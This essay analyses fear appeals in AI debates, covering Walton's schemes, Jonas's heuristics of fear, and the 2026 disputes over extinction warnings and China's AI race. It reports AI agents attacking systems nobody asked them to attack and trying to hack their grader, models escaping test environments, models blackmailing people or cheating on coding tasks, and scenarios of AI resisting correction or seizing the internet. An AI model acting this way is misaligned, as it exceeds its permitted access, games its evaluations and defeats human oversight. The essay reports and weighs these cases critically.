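# Appeals to fear in the AI debate: accusations of scaremongering over extinction risk and the race with China

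## When is an appeal to fear bad reasoning?

An appeal to fear (*argumentum ad metum*) argues for a conclusion by pointing to how frightening the alternative is. It is a fallacy when fear is used in place of evidence. In the public debate about artificial intelligence (AI), opponents make this complaint about two warnings in particular. The extinction warning is that advanced AI could kill all or most people, or permanently take control from them. The race warning is that China will overtake the United States in AI, with grave results, unless America moves faster or regulates less. Critics of either warning often call it scaremongering, which means spreading exaggerated or unfounded alarm, usually for the speaker's own gain. Whether they are right depends partly on the facts about AI and China, and partly on when a speaker may use fear as a reason.

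### The form of the fallacy

Logic textbooks commonly set out the fallacy like this:

- Either P is the case or Q is.
- Q would be frightening.
- So P must be the case.

An argument of this form is invalid, which means that both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. For example, a patient waiting for a biopsy result might reason that her lump is either harmless or cancer, that cancer is frightening, and that the lump is therefore harmless. To get from "either P or Q" to P, she needs to know that Q is false, and her fear of Q is not evidence that it is. The first premise is often faulty too. Someone who presents two options as the only ones when there are others commits a false dilemma. *Fallacies of Emotional Argument*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, warns against either/or choices that oversimplify a complicated issue or hide legitimate alternatives.

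Few people argue about AI in exactly this form. Their usual argument is closer to "this course leads to a fearful outcome, so we should avoid it". Because the conclusion is a recommendation, it matters how bad the outcome would be. The severity of cancer is not evidence that a patient has it, but it is an excellent reason for her to have a biopsy.

### Walton's account

The philosopher Douglas Walton wrote the first book on arguments of this practical kind, *Scare Tactics* (2000). In Walton's analysis a speaker who makes a fear appeal cites an outcome that the audience fears, recommends a course of action, and argues that the audience should take that course in order to avoid the outcome. Cummings (2012), in *Scaring The Public*, a paper on public health messages, gives Walton's underlying scheme:

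- If you do A, B will occur.
- B would be very bad for you.
- So you should not do A.

People reason from fear of a bad outcome whenever they decide not to drive on ice. Walton therefore refused to treat fear appeals as automatically fallacious, and proposed that listeners test them with critical questions. *Scare Tactics* (Snoeck Henkemans, 2001), a review of Walton's book of the same name, mentions two of these questions: whether there are other ways to avoid the bad outcome, and whether the recommended action has bad side effects. A speaker who cannot answer them has a weak argument. Walton reserved "fallacious" for an error or deception so severe that it blocks the purpose of the conversation.

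Walton considered fear out of place when two people are testing whether a claim is true, but thought it could be a proper consideration when they are deciding what to do. Other logicians whom Snoeck Henkemans reviews draw a similar line between descriptive and prescriptive conclusions. By that rule, "extinction would be terrible, so it must be likely" is bad reasoning, and so is "a Chinese victory would be terrible, so it must be close". In practice, one sentence can combine both kinds of conclusion. "We must act before it is too late" recommends action and also asserts a timetable.

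Walton also distinguished fear appeals from threats. Someone making a threat commits to causing the bad outcome, whereas in a fear appeal the outcome depends on nature, or at least nobody in the conversation has promised to cause it. Extinction warnings from companies building advanced AI don't fit this distinction neatly, because the companies aren't threatening anyone but are contributing to the danger.

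Walton (2010), in *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments*, suggested that bad fear appeals pass for good ones because people use a mental shortcut: "If it is fearful, avoid taking steps to whatever might lead to it." The shortcut resembles the full scheme, but anyone who relies on it skips the critical questions. Cummings defends such shortcuts in public health, where people's biases would otherwise blunt sound warnings. That defence seems to depend on the health authority having already asked the critical questions on the public's behalf, and the two sides of the AI debate dispute whether that has happened.

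Snoeck Henkemans finds Walton inconsistent on whether a fear appeal requires an intention to frighten. Lumer, in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, objects more broadly that Walton did not design the schemes to lead reliably to true beliefs and correct choices, and that many are fallacious as they stand. The scheme above does have an obvious gap. Its first premise is that B *will* occur, and hardly anyone can say that about either AI warning. People who give these warnings can claim only that there is a chance of B, which then has to be weighed.

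### Four tests

Walton's questions and the textbook fallacy together suggest four tests for a frightening argument.

1. Is the threat real, and does the speaker state it fairly? A one-in-fifty chance is worth worrying about, but a speaker who presents it as a certainty fails this test.
2. Does the threat bear on the conclusion? Evidence that AI systems can deceive their testers bears on how to test them. It has little to do with, say, a tax on data centres.
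3. Would the proposed action reduce the threat? A pause in one country might leave the worldwide danger nearly unchanged, and the repeal of a safety rule might not speed anyone up.
4. Has the speaker left out other options and their costs, or the costs of the recommended one?

A very frightening message can still be good reasoning. Cummings discusses a 1988 film by the American Lung Association that follows Hugh McCabe, a football coach and lifelong smoker, as he dies of lung cancer. Viewers see the X-rays of his lungs and, at the end, his coffin. Smoking causes lung cancer, the disease is a reason not to smoke, not smoking greatly lowers the risk, and the film leaves out no better way to avoid the disease.

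### Manipulation, and fear that fits the facts

Some people would object to the McCabe film anyway, saying that it manipulates viewers. Philosophers do not agree on how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. A workable definition for judging warnings is influencing people by bypassing their judgment instead of giving them reasons they can assess.

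Robert Noggle gives a more exact version of the trickery account. He holds that beliefs, emotions and patterns of attention each have a standard, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short of it. A belief falls short when it is false, an emotion when it does not suit the situation, and attention when it dwells too much on something less relevant to the choice. A speaker can therefore manipulate people using only true sentences, by keeping their attention fixed on one danger.

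Causing fear that fits the facts is different. Ferguson (2025) explains in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* that an emotion is fitting when it matches its object in both kind and amount. A smoker's fear of lung cancer is fitting, but a child's fear of monsters under the bed is not, because there are no monsters. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when viewers learn nothing new from them.

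Aristotle thought that fear makes people inclined to deliberate. According to Ferguson, he advised lawgivers to make faraway dangers seem close, so that citizens would stay on guard. This advice is a borderline case, because making a distant danger vivid can help people give it due weight, but making them believe it is near deceives them.

Sincere error is harder to classify. Claudia Mills, who also treats manipulation as a form of trickery, holds that manipulators must know their reasons are bad. On that view, someone who honestly but wildly overestimates the danger from AI or from China is wrong but not manipulative. Jason Hanna considers instead whether the reasons or mental states are objectively faulty, and on Hanna's view the same person might be manipulative.

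### What "scaremongering" accuses people of

The word "scaremongering" can make at least four accusations: that the claim is false, that the reasoning is bad, that the speaker has a selfish motive, and that the effect is harmful. People tend to conflate these, though they need different evidence. Research on AI systems, or on Chinese chips and models, can help show whether the claim is false. The four tests apply to the reasoning, which can be bad even where the danger is real. Harm depends on what audiences and governments do after hearing the warning. Someone who objects only to the harm may accept that the fear is fitting, but then needs to explain why its bad consequences should count for more than its accuracy.

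The accusation most easily mistaken for a refutation is that someone has a motive to spread fear. Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy. A company that sells burglar alarms gains when people fear burglars, but burglary may still be rising, and we can check that in police records. Likewise, an AI company might profit from safety rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, or from a race that brings it government contracts, but neither motive would show that the danger it describes is unreal.

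Motive does matter when the audience has to take the speaker's word. Testimony is evidence to the extent that the speaker would be likelier to give it if it were true than if it were false. Its weight is the ratio

P(speaker says it, given that it is true) ÷ P(speaker says it, given that it is false).

If the alarm company would announce a crime wave whatever the figures, the announcement is about as likely when burglary is falling as when it is rising, so it should hardly change a listener's mind in either direction. By the same reasoning, a warning deserves more weight if the speaker loses money or a job by giving it, although people who make such sacrifices can still be mistaken. If the speaker publishes evidence that others can check, motive matters much less, because listeners no longer depend on the speaker's honesty.

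### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. They show how the arithmetic works and are not estimates of anything. Suppose the US government is considering a law that would slow the development of the most advanced AI. The extinction warning, written as an argument for the law, runs:

- At the present pace there is some chance that AI causes a catastrophe for all humanity.
- The law would lower that chance.
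- The expected loss avoided (the size of the loss multiplied by the fall in its probability) is greater than the cost of the law.
- Therefore, the United States should pass the law.

The race warning, as an argument against it, runs:

- The law would raise the chance that China overtakes the United States in AI.
- That would be a grave loss.
- The law brings no benefit large enough to make up for it.
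- Therefore, the United States should not pass the law.

In this example, an AI catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and China overtaking would cause a loss of 200. The law lowers the chance of catastrophe from 4% to 2%, raises the chance of China overtaking from 20% to 35%, and adds 5 units of loss from compliance and delayed benefits.

A supporter who talks only about catastrophe multiplies 0.02 by 1,000 to get 20 units of expected loss avoided, then subtracts the cost of 5 for a net gain of 15. An opponent who talks only about China multiplies 0.15 by 200 to get 30 units of added expected loss, then adds the cost of 5 for a net loss of 35. Both use correct figures and arithmetic, but each misleads by leaving out the other's risk. Counting both risks gives 20 − 30 − 5, a net loss of 15.

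Even the full sum leaves out other options. Suppose compulsory safety testing would lower the chance of catastrophe from 4% to 3%, raise the chance of China overtaking from 20% to 22%, and cost 2 units.

| Option | Catastrophe: expected loss avoided | China overtaking: expected loss added | Cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow down | 20 | 30 | 5 | −15 |
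| Safety testing | 10 | 4 | 2 | +4 |

These verdicts all depend heavily on the example's assumptions. The balance for slowing down would be +5 if either it raised China's chance by 5 percentage points instead of 15 or the catastrophe counted as 2,000 units. Someone who thinks extinction is thousands of times worse than any national defeat will favour slowing down on almost any probabilities. The example also treats the two risks as separate, which they may not be. A Chinese laboratory that took the lead could cause the catastrophe itself, in which case an American slowdown would reduce the risk by less than the table shows.

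### Jonas and the worse forecast

Calculations like these need probabilities, and nobody has very good ones for a technology without precedent. The German-born American philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a rule for that situation in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that modern technology has extended the effects of human action far beyond what anyone can predict. Many of those effects fall on people not yet born, and our feelings do not respond to such people unprompted. Jonas concluded that we have a duty to cultivate fear on their behalf, by imagining distant harms as vividly as present ones. He called this a "heuristics of fear". As Ferguson explains, he thought people recognise evil more easily than good and disagree about it less, so a threat to something shows them how much they value it. Jonas wanted moral thinking to start with fear, but he expressly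 denied that it should end there.

Jonas advised in a later essay that when forecasts differ, we should "give ear to those that warn catastrophe" (quoted in Guillaume 2019, *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*). His reason is that "the existence or essence of man as a whole" must never be the stake in a gamble (*The Imperative of Responsibility*, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' review *Technology Philosophy and Faith*). If the optimists are wrong, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake.

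Jonas also wrote that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so it would be "the height of injustice" to mock them later because things turned out well. This is fair when people heeded the warning. But it would also excuse every false alarm, unless alarmists have to show that people acted on the warning and that their action plausibly made the difference.

The main objection to Jonas's rule is that every course of action has a frightening forecast. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made this objection to the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires regulation even without proof that an activity is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein wrote in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including inaction, creates some risk. Under the precautionary principle, Bertrand Guillaume argues,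 governments revise their measures as science advances, whereas for Jonas the mere possibility of the worst is enough. That difference probably leaves Jonas more exposed to the objection, because his rule would forbid both slowing AI development, which might let China dominate the world, and speeding it up, which might cause human extinction.

In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein grants that it makes sense to spend resources on preventing a small chance of complete disaster. A defender of Jonas could build on this and say that his rule does rank forecasts, since only threats to humanity as a whole override everything else, and the loss of a national lead is not one of them. Jonas put survival above liberty and was willing to accept a temporary absence of freedom to secure it, which led critics to call him authoritarian. But his imperative protects the "essence" of humanity as well as its existence,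 so someone who expects a Chinese victory to bring a permanent worldwide dictatorship can invoke it too. The only way to choose between the two forecasts is then to ask how likely each one is and what would make it less likely.

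## Are warnings of human extinction from AI scaremongering?

Warnings that AI could wipe out humanity predate the systems that now prompt them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case at length in *Superintelligence* in 2014. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Critics accuse such people of distracting the public from the harm AI already does, promoting AI, seeking rules that suit them, or speculating without evidence. All of these accusations resurfaced in September 2026, after a young researcher's resignation brought the warning to a far larger audience than earlier resignations had.

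### The Coxon resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He had worked for three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. Coxon said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate rather than a sham, and said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

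Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

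Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with the 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed more than the argument, because a large majority of Americans had since come to oppose local data centres. Within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, promised a bill to pause AI development, and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

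That weekend, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities without halting it. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, over the summer, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

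Others suspected a trick from the start. Two days after the resignation, the conservative site Legal Insurrection ran an article by Stauffer (2026), *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance found it odd that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. In October, Stan's *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (2026) reports, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing.

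### Distraction

The accusation that extinction warnings distract from present harms became prominent in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper whose title refers to language models that string words together without understanding them.

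Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written the paper, criticised the letter in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

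Part of their complaint is out of date. They called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’*.

Evidence from 2023 suggests that talk of extinction mostly did not crowd out other concerns about AI. President Biden's executive order that October followed months of publicity about extinction, yet it covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Campaigners against present harms also continued to raise money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which opposes biased AI, a three-year grant of $1.33 million, after a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for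 similar work. However, three of the four roundtables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that month dealt with subjects close to extinction.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in survey experiments that reading about extinction from AI did not make people less concerned about its present harms. The charge that extinction warnings distract from those harms therefore looks weak as a general claim, though nobody can say what governments and donors would have done without the warnings. The charge could still be right about a particular bill, if legislators spent their limited time on superintelligence and did nothing about biased hiring software.

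### Hype

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that advertises a technology by exaggerating its power. Serazio (2026) makes this charge against Coxon and Amodei in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. If AI can wipe out civilisation, Serazio writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". AI companies have to justify gigantic investments, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public.

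Ball goes further in his October 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that the industry imposed the extinction story on the public by cultivating a myth of geniuses who build machines no one else can understand, and that it now seems to believe its own myth. He was dismayed by how few journalists asked why Coxon and Hubinger should be authorities on the subject.

Serazio accepts that the risks can be real and that the warnings may help sales without anyone intending it, so his argument gives no reason to think the warnings are false. The warnings are also unusual as advertising, because they have led politicians in both major American parties to propose restrictions on the product. The charge of salesmanship doesn't fit Hinton, who left Google, or Coxon, who said he was leaving the industry altogether. Ball could answer that such people have come to believe the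 myth. But if people who profit from the warning are dismissed as salesmen and everyone else who gives it is dismissed as deceived, no speaker could count as evidence against the theory.

Ball's argument about expertise is stronger. Skill at training language models does not make anyone good at forecasting extinction. Hubinger studies the relevant problem for a living, but his 10% is a personal estimate, not the result of a method with a track record.

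### Self-interest

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech titled *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared people facing AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when we turn on the light, we find real creatures instead of a pile of clothes. He said that nobody can fully explain or predict what happens inside these systems, and called this "inherently very scary".

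David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to serve the companies they should restrain. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei answered that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, which were among its most important customers, and that it had supported SB 53, a Californian safety law whose stricter duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That answers at least part of the charge, because companies usually capture regulation by loading costs onto smaller rivals, and SB 53 spares those rivals its stricter duties.

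Amodei's plan for pacing is more open to suspicion. He asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that AI companies could coordinate a slowdown without legal risk, and he promises in his essay that they could do so "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and a general slowdown tends to benefit whichever company is ahead when it begins. Karpf objects to Amodei's remedy of letting the industry police itself, but agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous.

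The outside evaluators are meant to answer this kind of objection by letting people rely less on a company's word. The writer Ian Duncan doubts that they would be independent enough. In an essay published in Chinese by 虎嗅网 as *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), he argues that evaluators and the people they evaluate belong to the same circle of forty or fifty acquaintances. He recommends compulsory declarations of interest and independent replication of results, which seem sensible whether or not one fears extinction.

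In April 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" for withholding a new model, Claude Mythos, from general release on the grounds that it was dangerously good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos that month, and the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack. The test showed that the ability Anthropic warned about was real, but not that Mythos could break into a well-guarded network, because the simulated one had no active defenders.

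By September Altman was writing "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", in a post that Reece (2026) reproduces in *Pacing the frontier*. He promised to give outside evaluators the same access. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, he also said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any training run that it expects to increase capability significantly. These statements are consistent with what he said in April, since someone can think that a rival oversold one model and still want the whole industry to slow down. But they mean that Altman can't be cited in support of the view that talk of danger is only marketing.

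Money is a poor explanation for Coxon's warnings. He resigned two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) suggests ideology instead. Goertzel, an AI developer, traces Coxon's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Many of its members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity's future. Coxon's ties include a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation that finances much of the movement. Goertzel concludes that Coxon was a long-standing believer who chose when to act, but accepts that his fear seems heartfelt.

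If that is right, the resignation is weaker evidence of what Coxon saw inside the companies, because he would probably have been alarmed anyway. But his statement about what AI researchers believe does not depend on his history, and Hubinger and Benton confirmed it, at least for Anthropic.

### The critics' own interests

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) asked about the accusers' motives. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), and arguing that existing liability law can replace regulation. Every line he tracked predated the resignation and surged immediately after it.

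Johnston found that much of the posting and amplification came from an overlapping network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading The Future, an industry-backed political group. But commentators with no known industry ties also posted heavily, and a few on the left dismissed the fears as industry hype.

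Johnston went looking for accounts that promoted these arguments, so his sample cannot show what share of all criticism came from the industry. The surge is weak evidence of coordination, because any big news story makes people on every side post more. He isn't neutral either, since he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI and deserve scepticism too. Treating an industry campaign against the warnings as proof that they are true would be the genetic fallacy again.

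### Lack of evidence

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that there is almost no evidence for the danger of human extinction from AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. Their paper criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book argues that present training methods give AI systems strange preferences that nobody intended, and that once such systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

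Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. They argue that nobody watching our ancestors evolve could have predicted that people would love ice cream, and that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want when it gains power. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution acts only on the genome, which contains very little of what a brain ends up storing, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly. They think a human upbringing is a better comparison, and that upbringing shapes values fairly predictably. They also examine the book's examples of misbehaviour, such as models that blackmailed people or cheated on coding tasks, and conclude that this behaviour is too human to be evidence of alien drives.

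Barnett and colleagues call Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable because it discounts good behaviour. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting murder. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendliness shows little, since companies train their models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by that logic, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The analogy leaves out the training. If someone had corrected the coworker thousands of times until he brought cookies, the cookies would be weaker evidence of kindness, though still no evidence of poison.

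The essay also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers defended the book. One argued that some dangerous behaviour may not show up until systems are very capable, so its absence today proves little. Another thought alien preferences were irrelevant, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous enough. Both replies have some force, but a theory that makes predictions only about machines that do not exist yet cannot yet be tested, so it deserves less confidence.

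The events of 2026 supply some of the missing evidence. In the OpenAI incident that worried Amodei, a swarm of agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Barnett and colleagues had listed reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success, among the most plausible risks because existing systems already did it, so this incident counts as evidence by their own standard. Nobody was hurt. The incident shows that AI agents can break into computers in pursuit of a score, but not that they want anything that would require killing people.

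Surviving the next ten years would be only weak evidence against warnings of human extinction. If Hubinger puts the risk over that period at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, survival is 90% likely on Hubinger's view and 99.9% likely on the sceptic's, so it would barely favour the sceptic. Predictions about smaller events are more useful. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If the most capable agents are nowhere near able to do this by late 2027, he was too pessimistic.

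The argument from such incidents to extinction assumes that AI systems will become able to overpower humanity before their developers have found and fixed these faults. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers get only one try, because a system strong enough to kill everyone could also prevent any correction. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages. They compare AI at such a stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world, and they expect engineers to observe and correct problems while AI has that sort of power.

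Amodei is closer to Barnett and colleagues on this point than his critics might expect. In January 2026 he criticised the "doomerism" of earlier years for exaggerated language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He regards today's models as a "gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong, and thinks that another year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. This assumes that people can learn from weaker systems how to make stronger ones safe. Barnett and colleagues believe this too, but they are confident that there will be time to apply the lessons, whereas Amodei worries that AI which helps to build its own successors will leave too little time.

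## Is "China will win the AI race" scaremongering?

On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei published his plan for slowing down, President Trump dismissed the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" as a "HOAX" on social media. He also raised a fear about China, writing of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and saying that "the only one that is happy about it is China" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). The day before, he had told reporters that he wanted America to stay in front "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

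In another post Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's earlier charge that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture. Companies seek regulatory capture because it is profitable, but Trump says the rules would ruin the companies asking for them. Both men could be right if the companies want mild rules that keep rivals out and only strict rules would ruin them. In that case, Trump's remark is relevant to how strict the rules should be, not to whether the danger is a hoax.

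### The race warning in lobbying

American technology companies have invoked China for almost a decade when asking for money or resisting rules. The fullest account is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Transformer covers AI policy, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving has close links with Anthropic and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Given this funding, Transformer might be expected to be hard on people who cite China to oppose safety rules, but it also reports that Coefficient Giving financed institutions that shaped the Biden administration's policy of containing China.

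Several of the episodes below involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

| Year | Who | Use of the race warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put America behind Chinese competitors |
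| 2023 | Marc Andreessen, investor | Called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay opposing safety regulation |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, his firm | Paid for a website which said that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI" |
| 2025 | American Edge Project, funded by Meta | Ran advertisements about the race with China, while its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China |
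| 2025 | Leading the Future | Raised over $100 million for election campaigns, partly to oppose policies that help China gain "global AI superiority" |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on Trump's AI Action Plan, including in a request for looser copyright rules |

One official who dealt with Altman's claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". A press photographer captured Zuckerberg's notes for the hearings. They included the claim that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies", according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power. AI Now also describes a 2021 letter in which twelve former security officials opposed antitrust bills on similar grounds. *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

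None of this makes China less capable, and Transformer accepts that some of these people believe what they say. But if companies cite China against privacy rules, break-ups, copyright and safety tests, they would probably cite it whatever China was doing. Their warning therefore needs outside evidence, as the burglar-alarm company's warning of a crime wave did. It rests on four assumptions, each of which needs different evidence: that China is close behind, that its government is racing towards AGI, that regulation would cost America its lead, and that a Chinese lead would do grave harm.

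### How far behind is China?

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models. It was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had evaluated. CAISI treated AI models like students sitting an exam, and estimated their ability and the difficulty of the questions together, using the formula

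P(model solves task) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

It then looked for when American models had reached the same ability. DeepSeek's own results, on benchmarks it had selected, made V4 look only about two months behind. But on a private programming test, V4 scored 44%, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek itself acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article.

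The gap seemed to shrink over the summer. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. Percentages like these can mislead, because scores bunch together on tests where every good model gets nearly full marks. V4 scored 97% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5, but trailed far behind on the private programming test.

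Results from cyberattack tests are mixed. In July, Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's Jack Clark, reported a British government finding that leading open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models nearest the frontier were Chinese. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released that month, on the 32-step simulated attack that Claude Mythos had been the first to complete in April. Kimi K3 finished it once in ten attempts, but on average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, which the best American models did for 20 of the flaws on average.

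By late November, American restrictions seemed to be widening the gap again. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports delays to leading Chinese models, and Ahmed (2026) says in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the models may fall up to nine months behind.

So China is less than a year behind, and perhaps only a few months. Samm Sacks, a China scholar who criticises talk of a race, nevertheless called the gap "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It isn't an exaggeration to say that China could catch up, but there is little evidence that it is about to win.

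### Is Beijing racing towards AGI?

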